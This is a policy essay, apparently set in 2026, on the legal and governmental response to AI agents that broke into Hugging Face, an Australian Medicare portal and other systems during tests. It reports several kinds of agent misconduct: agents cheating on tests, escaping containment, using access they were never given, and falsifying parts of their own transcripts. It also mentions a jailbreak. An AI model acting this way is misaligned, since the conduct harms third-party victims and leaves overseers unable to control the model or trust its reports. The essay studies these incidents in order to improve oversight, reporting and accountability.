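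Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, argued that only the first company to have such an incident could honestly claim not to have known what its agents might do. This is more convincing for future break-ins than for most of the known ones, which happened before anyone had recognised such an incident, although OpenAI had warnings from May onwards that its agents were going online without permission. But the act's wording seems to require something closer to knowing that a particular agent is breaking into Hugging Face than to knowing that agents sometimes break into systems.

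Federal officials did not appear eager to test the law in court. In September, FBI Director Kash Patel suggested that the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone in AI who broke criminal law, but the FBI had not announced any investigation.

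Civil law offers more options, because many civil claims do not depend on intent. A victim could argue that a company was negligent, or that its model was a defective product. The Federal Trade Commission could treat poor safeguards as an unfair business practice. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared a careless developer to the owner of a tiger who leaves the cage unlocked. American courts can usually hold the owner of a wild animal liable for injuries even if the cage was locked. Ohm urged senators to consider similar strict liability when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

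Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, brought the first civil case after the Hugging Face attack. It sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September under the state's computer-access law, seeking no damages but an injunction forbidding OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The group may struggle to show that it has a right to sue over a break-in at somebody else's company, and the California law also generally concerns people who act knowingly. But if the group won an injunction, a court could punish OpenAI for a later intrusion without a new law.

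### What the companies changed

The companies' own measures were the quickest to affect how they tested and trained their models. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and receives scores, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because one had gained limited internet access, so the repairs made after the Hugging Face attack had evidently not solved the problem.

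OpenAI described its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually look for ways out so that staff can close them. After a halt order, a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. This helps only if someone gives the order, and in June staff had seen no need to. OpenAI also now requires a written, evidence-based safety argument and a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents.

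Anthropic added new monitors and kept searching its old records. There it found the visa applications and a false homicide tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. They criticised a delay of roughly two months.

All these measures are voluntary, so OpenAI or Anthropic could weaken them without breaking a law. The public mostly has to trust the companies' descriptions of them. The outside audits promised in the accord could eventually provide a check, if the auditors have enough access and can publish what they find.

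### Binding duties or room for companies

The voluntary system favors companies that do not search for incidents. Anthropic searched its records, found the visa applications and reported them, and the government publicly described the model's conduct as "fraudulent". A company that never searched would have received no such criticism. Hoefer notes that a candid incident report can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. A binding duty would reduce this disadvantage for honest companies if it covered searching as well as reporting.

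The dates show why a duty to search is needed. Most reporting deadlines start when a company discovers an incident. A 72-hour deadline would have helped Australia, because OpenAI waited 30 days to report the Medicare intrusion after discovering it. It would have helped the police in Philadelphia much less, because most of that delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip.

At a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, raised one of the two main arguments against new rules. He wondered how effective a regulation could be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed by then (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). The delays to the American cyber reporting law make his worry reasonable, but it applies mainly to detailed technical rules. Improvements in AI agents would not make a duty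 to tell victims promptly outdated, for example.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy non-profit, argued that existing law can hold operators responsible. People designed the test environments, issued the passwords and supervised the runs, so courts can ask whether they took reasonable care. His argument is a useful answer to companies that describe their agents as uncontrollable. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and a victim cannot sue over an intrusion that nobody has told it about.

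Senators had also raised competition with China in September. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared the concern. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. The concern about China is an objection to slowing development. Reporting an incident takes staff time, but it would not stop a company from training its next model.

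Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Democrats on its Oversight Committee promised investigations and new restrictions on AI companies. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said developers could not call their models too strong to control if they left gaps in their own systems. Two House Democrats and a Republican had already outlined the SAFE AI Act, a bill that would include civil penalties. Trump could veto it, and in September he said companies should police themselves.

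## How far does the cyber record carry over to AI?

The cyber record is a good guide to what governments will do when a foreign state attacks with AI. It is a weaker guide to accidents like those of 2026, because the two kinds of incident differ in five ways that affect how fast anyone can respond.

### Five differences

Nobody intended the 2026 break-ins, which should make attribution faster than it was in the cyber cases. In those cases, investigators had to work out a motive and officials had to consider how the accused state might react, whereas a company can admit an accident without admitting aggression. The lack of intent should also delay penalties, because liability under American hacking law depends on what the defendant knew.

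The evidence is also held by different parties. The developers had most of it in the 2026 break-ins, but Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, point out that neither the victim nor the company hosting a model can by itself link an attack to a customer's account. A court can order OpenAI to produce its logs, which no court could make the GRU do. That should make attribution much faster once someone asks the right company, but if nobody asks and the company doesn't look, the victim may never find out who was responsible. Many AI accidents will therefore probably be traced quickly, but some will never be traced. Saunders, in *The Model Hacked Its Own Exam*, notes that OpenAI could in principle have said nothing and let an unidentified attacker take the blame. That would have been risky because Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server, but another victim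 might have no such clue.

Attribution will probably take longer for AI incidents because more parties could be responsible. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), a paper on military AI, separates three questions that each need their own answer: which state's system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. With a commercial agent, the model's maker, the customer running it, and perhaps an outsider who tricked it could also be responsible. In July 2026, only a few companies could have built agents that capable, so there were few suspects. There will be more as capable models spread.

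The responsible party may also be a company under the government's own law instead of a foreign state. That should speed up the response, since officials can demand documents without fearing retaliation. But the government may depend on the company. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated crises, run with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which criminals exploited a model whose developer the state had funded and publicly backed. Acting against the developer meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset, and the officials had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. Such dependence should slow penalties, and it may help explain why Washington chose a voluntary accord. Foreign governments also have less power over a company than its home government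 does. Australia can set conditions for OpenAI's business there, but most of OpenAI's records and staff are in the United States.

Finally, agents can repeat an attack much faster than people can. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, argue that human limits have kept cyberattacks from deciding conflicts. Analysts can study only so many targets, and a team needs time to rebuild its tools after using them. They also cite the scholar Lennart Maschmeyer's argument that attackers who gain speed usually lose intensity or control. Agents could loosen these limits, because an attacker can run more copies without hiring more people. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, also expects AI to change the characteristics that have kept most cyber operations tactical, though some more than others. Fast repetition should lead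 officials to mount emergency defences sooner, because they cannot assume they have weeks before the next attack. Formal attribution may slow if new incidents keep arriving before investigators finish with the first.

### The industrial accident

Some security specialists think cyberattacks are the wrong comparison for the 2026 break-ins. In *Downwind of the Labs*, Mogull (2026), chief analyst of the Cloud Security Alliance, compares them to a chemical leak that drifts over a town. A faulty CrowdStrike update disabled about 8.5 million computers and grounded airlines, but everyone directly affected had chosen to install the product. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI that covered OpenAI's tests. Mogull thinks the break-ins may be the first meaningful cases where this kind of accident directly hit an organisation with no relationship to the company that caused it.

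Attribution matters less after an industrial accident than after a cyber incident, because people usually know who owns the plant. They argue instead about whether the owner took enough care and who pays for the damage. Governments also inspect plants before accidents happen. If AI incidents are treated like industrial accidents, the events to watch for are the first compulsory inspection and the first compensation payment, neither of which had happened by early December 2026.

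The comparison fits the test accidents well on penalties and prevention. A regulator can require better containment without proving that an agent had a motive or that a manager wanted it to break in. The comparison fits less well on detection, because a chemical leak has a location, while an agent can get in through other people's accounts without the victim noticing, as happened to companies that Claude broke into. No one can claim compensation until someone works out whose agent it was. The comparison fails when people use agents to attack on purpose.

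People who accept the comparison disagree about what follows from it. In 1984, after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that complex systems will sometimes fail in unexpected ways even under flawless management. He called these failures "normal accidents" and suggested that society might redesign or abandon some technologies. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) accepts that accidents are inevitable but argues against banning categories of experiment. It favors building response teams instead, as computer scientists did after the Morris worm.

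That history supports the case for response teams, but it also shows how slowly people built them. When the Melissa virus struck in 1999, more than a decade after CERT began, much of the world still had no team to call. Getting strangers in different countries to trust one another was the hard part, and that work continued until about 2005. The essay concedes that AI will not allow that much time. Its view of legible accidents as "a gift" also depends on the next accident doing as little damage as the last. If a single accident could do billions of dollars of damage, the chance to learn from it would be a poor reason to allow the experiment.

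### Whether July 2026 was a warning shot

In AI policy, a warning shot is a limited accident that reveals a danger in time to prevent a larger one. The newsletter essay *What happened* calls a warning shot "clean" if AI is unambiguously at the centre. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description because no person directed it, the harm was limited, and OpenAI confirmed what had happened. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) used the phrase the next day, and policy researchers soon used it too.

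CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) notes that the agents attacked because they were trying to cheat on a test, and that cheating is common. This is a stronger argument for concern than the drama of the escape. It cites METR's finding that, on METR's hardest tasks, at least one in six successful completions by frontier models involved cheating. More capable models that cheat could do more damage. One of the models in the attack was also unreleased, and the federal government had no oversight of models that companies use only internally. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, likewise expect more significant incidents unless control improves as quickly as capability.

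But a warning works only if someone acts on it, and *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several earlier signals that people mostly ignored. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims. AI did roughly 75 percent of the work. The attacker also used Claude against a large water utility, where the model, unprompted, identified the computers that control physical equipment as a valuable target. On 1 July 2026, the security company Sysdig reported JadePuffer, apparently the first ransomware attacker run by AI from start to finish. Neither case prompted much of a response in Washington.

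The essay suggests that the July incident may have drawn more attention than earlier attacks partly because the AI companies stressed its importance, whereas small security firms had described the earlier ones. That is plausible, but the victims' nationality may matter as much. American politicians have less reason to respond to the theft of Mexican tax records than to an American company's attack on a company their constituents use.

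People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same incident. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern's objection that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One person sees a warning where another sees a small bug that engineers can patch, and a third may see a sales pitch. A commentary in Lawfare said OpenAI's apology for the break-in "doubles as an advertisement" because the company presented the break-in as evidence of its models' ability rather than as negligence.

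Even companies that take a warning seriously may not slow down. *Strategic Preemption* shows why with a model of two developers racing for a prize that only the winner gets. In a simplified version, the leader receives the prize *V* and the follower receives *S*, which is close to zero. Both also bear the expected cost of a disaster, *pD*, where *p* is its probability and *D* the damage. The advantage of leading is then

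*(V − pD) − (S − pD) = V − S*

The harm from a disaster, *D*, cancels out of the incentive to race, so a warning that raises everyone's estimate of *D* leaves that incentive unchanged. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that a developer who thinks itself safer than its rival may speed up in response. A warning helps if it leads governments to make developers pay for the harm they cause.

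The cancellation depends on both developers suffering equally. That assumption is reasonable for a catastrophe that hits everyone, but not for a smaller accident, where the company responsible faces most of the lawsuits and loses customers. OpenAI paused some of its work after July, though only for days or weeks.

The July attack produced more official activity than any earlier AI incident. On 3 August, the day the House committee asked for its briefing, 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its data. But most of the response was voluntary, so a better test is whether Congress passes a binding law. A bill to require reports of serious AI incidents was already before the House on 25 June, 26 days before OpenAI accepted responsibility. If it passes, the attack will resemble the focusing events that led to earlier cyber laws by reviving existing proposals.

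### Acting before any harm

The United States acted faster against two AI models that had caused no known harm than against the companies whose agents broke into other people's systems. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

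Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains the likely legal basis. Export-control law covers some information as well as goods, and the department can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without consulting the public. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that lawyers could not check the reasoning because the government did not publish the order.

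The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that could help someone operate a cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had turned up only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. IT Brief UK observed that the concern was about safeguards rather than alleged direct harm. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

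The second case involved cryptography. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that in private talks under way since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause, partly because officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether all of them paused. interstice (2026), a blogger who reposted the article, highlighted its report that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models.

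These cases weaken the idea that governments act only after a disaster. The essay *Warning shots* also rejects that idea, comparing AI to nuclear weapons, whose potential governments understood before anyone had detonated one. It argues that politicians may act early if they see AI as a threat to their own lives and power. The request to pause cryptography research fits this argument, since broken encryption would expose the government's own secrets. But when governments understood the potential of nuclear weapons, their first response was to build them, so recognizing a danger early can also start a race.

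A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that Commerce officials could act by letter, as the TSA could after the Colonial Pipeline attack, while no official had comparable power over a company's internal tests. The speed of the order also drew criticism. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that it amounted to the compulsory approval of new models that President Trump had just ruled out, with even less process. The order also addressed a different danger. It restricted who could use two released models, while the incident less than four weeks later involved agents escaping from a test inside OpenAI. Governments seem more ready to act early when an adversary may gain a capability than when a company may lose control of one.

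### Three invented cases

Three imaginary incidents help show what the record predicts. In the first, a foreign military intelligence service uses AI agents to cut power to two million people in a NATO country. The agents reopen the circuit breakers whenever engineers close them, and the blackout lasts three days, but nobody is known to have died. In the second, an American developer's agent escapes from a test and deletes the records of a company that schedules cargo for ports. Ports in six countries stop for a week, at a cost of $3 billion. In the third, agents wipe the computers of 200 town councils and leave no ransom demand. Investigators recognise the model as one that a Chinese company released for anyone to download, but they do not know who ran it.

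The percentages below are judgements based on a few cases. All periods start when the incident becomes public.

| Response | State attack on a grid | Agent accident | Unknown operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A government formally blames the state within six months (75%) | The developer's role becomes public within 30 days (80%) | No government names the operator within a year (60%) |
| Penalties | Sanctions or charges within a year, and no military reply (65%) | A regulator fines the developer within two years (55%) | Nobody stands trial within two years (80%) |
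| Norms | No new binding treaty within five years (90%) | Several governments agree on voluntary rules for warning foreign victims within two years (50%) | No international limits on releasing such models within three years (85%) |
| Defences | Emergency orders to power companies within 30 days (75%) | A binding law on testing or reporting in the United States within two years (60%) | Technical warnings within a week, but no new binding duty within a year (70%) |

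**The power grid** case is the closest to the cyber record. Of the eight famous incidents, five led to a formal accusation within six months. The estimate here is a little higher because a long blackout puts more pressure on officials than stolen data does. The use of AI should not matter much, since intelligence agencies would still look for intercepted orders and a motive.

The prediction about penalties is less secure. Earlier attacks on power supplies were short, and governments responded lightly. Bahrami and colleagues propose comparing how fast an attacker can do damage with how fast the defender can repair it. If AI agents do damage faster than engineers can repair it, a temporary outage becomes a lasting one, and the victim might respond as it would to a bombing. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) predicts that AI will intensify competition between states, but that the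 wish to avoid undue escalation will probably still restrain them. Deaths would be the most likely reason for states to abandon that restraint. A military response to an AI-caused blackout that killed nobody would refute the prediction about penalties and suggest that governments treat AI attacks differently from earlier cyberattacks.

A new treaty is unlikely because any member can block the UN's cyber talks. In September 2026 the United States rejected international controls on AI while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Emergency orders are much easier to issue where a regulator already has the power to do so. If a regulator with that power still took months to act, the pipeline rules would be weaker evidence for this than they seem.

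The industrial comparison is the better guide to the accident. The developer would hold the records, and most large developers now search them more carefully than they did in early 2026. California's reporting law would probably also apply, given the scale of the damage. A lag of several months would show that the changes companies made after July had not worked.

Victims would sue within weeks, but fines are harder to predict. The European Commission might still have to prove that its AI law covers tests, and American officials have preferred voluntary measures. A binding American law is more likely than not, because port shutdowns would affect voters and Congress already has bills it could pass. Mogull expects governments to use "a sledgehammer instead of a screwdriver" if the industry fails to control itself. Two years without a binding American law would be strong evidence that AI accidents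 don't work as focusing events and that the companies have become too important to regulate.

States would probably respond most slowly to an attack whose operator is unknown. The tracing method that Chocron and colleagues propose depends on a company that hosts the model and keeps logs, so it does not cover people who run a model on their own computers. Covino and colleagues also expect attribution to get harder as downloadable models improve. Nearly half of the incidents in EuRepoC's recent quarterly counts had no attribution. A serious attack would get more attention than most of those, but investigators would have no ransom address or customer account to trace. A quick arrest would count against this prediction, especially if it came from ordinary detective work on rented servers or payments.

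Officials would want to act against the model, but they could not recall the copies. When Shamir and colleagues introduced a downloadable rival model in the second half of their exercises, the officials lost the influence over the developer that they had relied on in the first half. The most likely result is a restriction on government use of Chinese models, which would not hinder the attacker. Some politicians would probably also blame China within days because the model is Chinese. That is very weak evidence of who carried out the attack, since anyone could have downloaded the model. The Chinese hackers of 2025, for example, chose an American one.

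### Blaming a state for an accident

An accident could also look like an attack by a foreign state for the first few days. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) tested how officials might react. They ran four exercises in which current and former American officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. The players faced a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had done it.

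The players' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If an AI agent was acting alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the agent spread. Because they could not do both, a government that wrongly blamed China in the first week might threaten the country whose help it needed most.

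An escaped agent may work through stolen accounts and servers in several countries, including government servers, so investigators could easily find evidence that wrongly implicates a state. *Democratic Accountability* notes that, under the second edition of the Tallinn Manual, an operation's origin in government computers is "usually insufficient evidence" that the state was responsible. In July 2026, eight days passed between Hugging Face cutting off its intruders and OpenAI accepting responsibility. Hugging Face did not accuse a country during that time, but nobody had died, and a deadly incident might create more pressure to blame one.

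Careful governments have usually taken weeks or months to accuse a state. That delay is useful here because most accidents would come to light sooner if the developer searched its records. For the port accident, the chance that a government formally blames the wrong state is perhaps 5 percent. The chance that a senior politician wrongly suggests a state was responsible before the developer comes forward is closer to 40 percent. These risks would rise if governments started to treat a fast accusation as a success in itself, or if follow-up attacks seemed imminent. Players in the exercises favoured more aggressive action when they were unsure whether another attack was coming.

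States could also pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. A government caught attacking a power grid might claim that an experimental agent had escaped from one of its laboratories. Outsiders would need the agent's instructions to disprove this, and only that government would have them. If other governments accepted the excuse, the attacker could easily avoid sanctions. Other governments could discourage such claims by demanding compensation for accidents too.

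### A published forecast

In 2025 the State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, predicted that an attack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN within a year. The State of AI Report's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* counted the prediction as correct only if a specific attack caused an urgent Security Council session or formal NATO consultations. A scheduled debate would not count.

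The Security Council did discuss AI agents on 23 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reported that it was the council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told ambassadors that the agents had taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human". But the session came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and France, which held the council's presidency in September, had convened it to coincide with the General Assembly. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded the forecast "Partial", although it was a miss by the original criteria.

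The publication's overall record is mixed, with 33 of its 69 graded forecasts since 2018 counted as hits and 13 as partly right. The idea behind this forecast may still prove correct if there is a larger attack. The power grid case is the most likely of the three hypothetical cases to prompt an emergency meeting at the UN or NATO, with about an even chance of one within a month. The chance is nearer 15 percent for the port accident, because the affected governments would be dealing with a company rather than an enemy.

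## What would speed up the next response?

In the AI accidents of 2026, most of the delay came before any government knew there was a problem. The easiest way to speed up the next response is therefore probably to require AI developers to search their own records and tell victims immediately. An independent investigator, rehearsals or a crisis line to Beijing would have saved less time in those accidents, but could matter more in a deadly one.

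### Telling victims and keeping logs

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an agent breaks out. OpenAI discovered the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal after 54 days and told Australia after 84. A law requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have cut the 84 days to 55. If the law had also required OpenAI to review its agents' records within a week of each run, and the review had caught the intrusion, Australia would have been told after about eight days.

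*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents to a government agency, which could then coordinate emergency containment and investigate the cause. Before releasing a model, its developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the model is safe enough. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, even if nobody was harmed. But one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so it might not have had such a case.

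*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) suggests that a company could send a simple notice first and the details later if a full report would get in the way of fixing the problem. The EU's network security directive already works in similar stages. Notifying the government doesn't by itself warn the victim, so a law would need to require both.

The notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI wrote to a general government inbox in Australia. Since 2022 an Internet standard has let any website publish a file naming its security contact, and a law could require developers to try that contact and then telephone. Developers also need a contact for incoming reports, as NIST, NSA and CISA recommend in their voluntary practices. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of AI cloud services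 in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38 percent of incidents.

Logs have to last long enough for someone to search them. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for logs from systems it classes as high-risk. Anthropic found its fourth break-in between 182 and 242 days after it happened, so a company that deleted its logs after six months could have lost the evidence. Keeping logs for a year would be safer. The agents should also have no access to the recording system, since OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some transcripts. Sidhu and colleagues propose keeping records of the organisation's decisions as well as the agent's actions. At OpenAI, such records could show outsiders why staff let the tests continue in June.

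The hardest objection to answer about a reporting duty is that nobody has agreed what companies should report. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the American cyber reporting law still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it. Definitions of AI incidents vary even more. Sidhu and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, a public archive, includes near misses, while the EU's AI Act generally requires actual harm. The act sets reporting deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. It is also unclear how to count repeated failures. The attack on Hugging Face, which roughly 700 agents joined, could count as one incident or hundreds.

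A duty to tell victims avoids most of this difficulty. If a company's agent has entered someone's computers without permission, the company should tell the owner, however small the damage. Reports to a regulator serve a different purpose, so they can have a different definition of a reportable incident and a longer deadline. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) likewise argues that policymakers should tie cyber reporting rules to specific public purposes.

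### How far the experts agree

Support for stronger reporting rules has grown. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incident reports. Satya Thallam, a co-author, now thinks Congress could plausibly set up a reporting regime (*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, 2026). According to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026), written for the think tank CSIS, calls for mandatory reporting of testing breaches and enforceable containment standards. LawAI, the legal institute where Arnold and Llerena work, wants mandatory reporting backed by powers to investigate.

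They disagree more about what went wrong. Thallam blames faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. Mehta also finds deep flaws in the way governments oversee AI. If Thallam is right, enforcing those standards would prevent many accidents, and new AI rules could wait. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) wants the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. An investigation could test Thallam's explanation, but lawmakers need not wait for its results to give victims a right to prompt notice.

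Experts also differ over which models to watch. Sidhu and colleagues discuss monitoring only for systems already in service, but most of the known break-ins happened during tests. Arnold and Llerena want reporting laws to give more attention to models that companies use internally before releasing them, and the 2026 record supports this.

### Tracing an agent to its operator

Hugging Face cut off its intruders on 13 July but did not learn whose agents they were until a week later. A tracing system could shorten such delays by matching the victim's records with the developer's. The victim would send developers some unusual commands from the attack and the times they arrived, and each developer would search its logs for them. The victim could also plant a distinctive string of text where an intruding agent was likely to read it, so that it would appear in the developer's transcript.

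A victim may not know which developers to ask, so a government office could forward its request to all of them. Once OpenAI investigated its own alert, it took about a day to make the connection, so a good forwarding system might have saved Hugging Face most of the week. It would not have helped those of Anthropic's first victims whose reactions are known, because they had not noticed an intrusion.

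Another proposal, from Center for AI Policy's *AI Agents*, is a public register where companies would list powerful agents before release, with an emergency contact for each. CISA could suspend dangerous agents. The register would help an investigator who already knew which agent was responsible. But an intruding agent would not have to show its registration, and an agent in an internal test might not be on the register. Internet addresses also have registered owners, but attackers have long avoided being traced through them by using other people's computers.

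The harm to privacy depends on whose logs the developer searches. Transcripts of internal tests contain few customer secrets, so keeping and searching them does little harm. Customers' conversations can include medical problems, legal disputes and unreleased products. Sidhu and colleagues warn that others can sometimes re-identify people even after their names are removed. A reasonable compromise would let developers search customer logs only for specific text that a victim supplies, and would require a court order before they revealed a customer's identity, except in an emergency.

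None of this works when people run a downloaded model on their own computers, so the victim's records would matter more. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill, could improve those records. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), it would direct NIST to publish standards for how organisations verify what agents do on their systems.

### An investigator with legal powers

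An independent review board would give the public a reliable explanation sooner after an accident. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Arnold and Llerena argued in *The Guardian* that no agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research could examine it only under conditions OpenAI set.

Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American plane crashes. It can demand documents and testimony, and airlines must preserve wreckage and records. An AI version would investigate only after a defined trigger, limit its inquiry to that incident and protect confidential information. With such powers, investigators could have asked OpenAI for its May warnings as well as its July transcripts.

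The disbanded Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no such powers or full-time members, took almost eight months to investigate Microsoft, even though the company cooperated. A full-time staff might work faster, but the NTSB commonly takes one to two years to finish a report. It usually publishes preliminary findings within about 30 days. For AI incidents, those would be more useful than the final report, because a developer could have replaced the model before the final report came out.

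American law also bars plaintiffs from using the NTSB's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A similar rule would partly answer the worry that companies will hide mistakes to avoid being sued. Victims should still be able to use the underlying logs as evidence, because otherwise a company could keep damaging records out of court by giving them to the board.

The most serious objection is that the board might not find enough independent experts. Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies under investigation or their competitors. The board could hire outside groups such as METR, but some of these depend on the companies for access to models. The board would need its own budget for staff and computing, and rules to keep people from investigating recent employers. Johnson reported another objection, from Republicans who would rather have the government enforce existing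 laws. But somebody has to find out what happened before the government can punish a violation.

Congress would also have to give the board more protection than its predecessor had, since a departmental memo was enough to remove all of that board's members. A board created by statute would be harder to abolish, but it would not be safe from political pressure. President Trump removed the vice chair of the NTSB, which is also a statutory board, in 2025.

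### When an incident becomes international

Governments also lose time deciding whether an incident in one country concerns the others. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria, applied in order, that lead to one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means other countries should get information or help, and "discard" means no international response.

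| Criterion | Question | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes |
| 2. Scope | Does existing law exclude such cases? | Possibly, if the EU's research exemption applies |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI assist with weapons of mass destruction, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? | Probably a loss of control |
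| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? | Arguably, after Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July |
| 5. Harm | Was there a recognised harm, and was it at least "severe", the fourth of five levels? | Harm, but probably not severe |
| 6. Spread | Does containment need several countries? | Apparently not |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | None known |
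| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness elsewhere? | Yes, if the attack could easily have been worse |

An incident can reach "escalate" through the third criterion alone, without any confirmed harm, or by causing severe harm that spreads across borders. The fourth criterion lets assessors judge small incidents with the same cause together.

The attack on Hugging Face therefore rates "escalate" if the agents' escape counts as a loss of control. If it doesn't, the near-miss criterion probably makes the attack an "alert". Arnold and Llerena consider "loss of control" hard to define. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* similarly found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

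Either rating would have justified telling other governments by 21 July, 51 days before OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare intrusion. But OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July did not lead Australia to the intruder in its own systems. A useful alert would have to include technical details that officials could search for.

Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten incidents. For each, they asked whether the framework would have triggered escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see whether the result changed. They rated five incidents "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude would have triggered escalation immediately. An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, would have triggered only an alert, because researchers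 found it before it caused much harm.

The test revealed weaknesses in existing laws. Most triggers in EU and California law require harm, but a developer may see a dangerous event without learning whether it caused any. The laws also apply to each incident separately. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, but each image alone might have fallen below the threshold for severe harm.

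The results for that case also show how much the method depends on judgement. Gomez and colleagues say the images passed the severity test once they assessed them together, although the case did not reach the fourth level in any single category of harm. They designed the criteria, chose the incidents and decided the ratings themselves. They acknowledge that other assessors might disagree, and recommend exercises with a wider group. The ten cases are a useful check for gaps, but they don't show how often the framework would raise false alarms.

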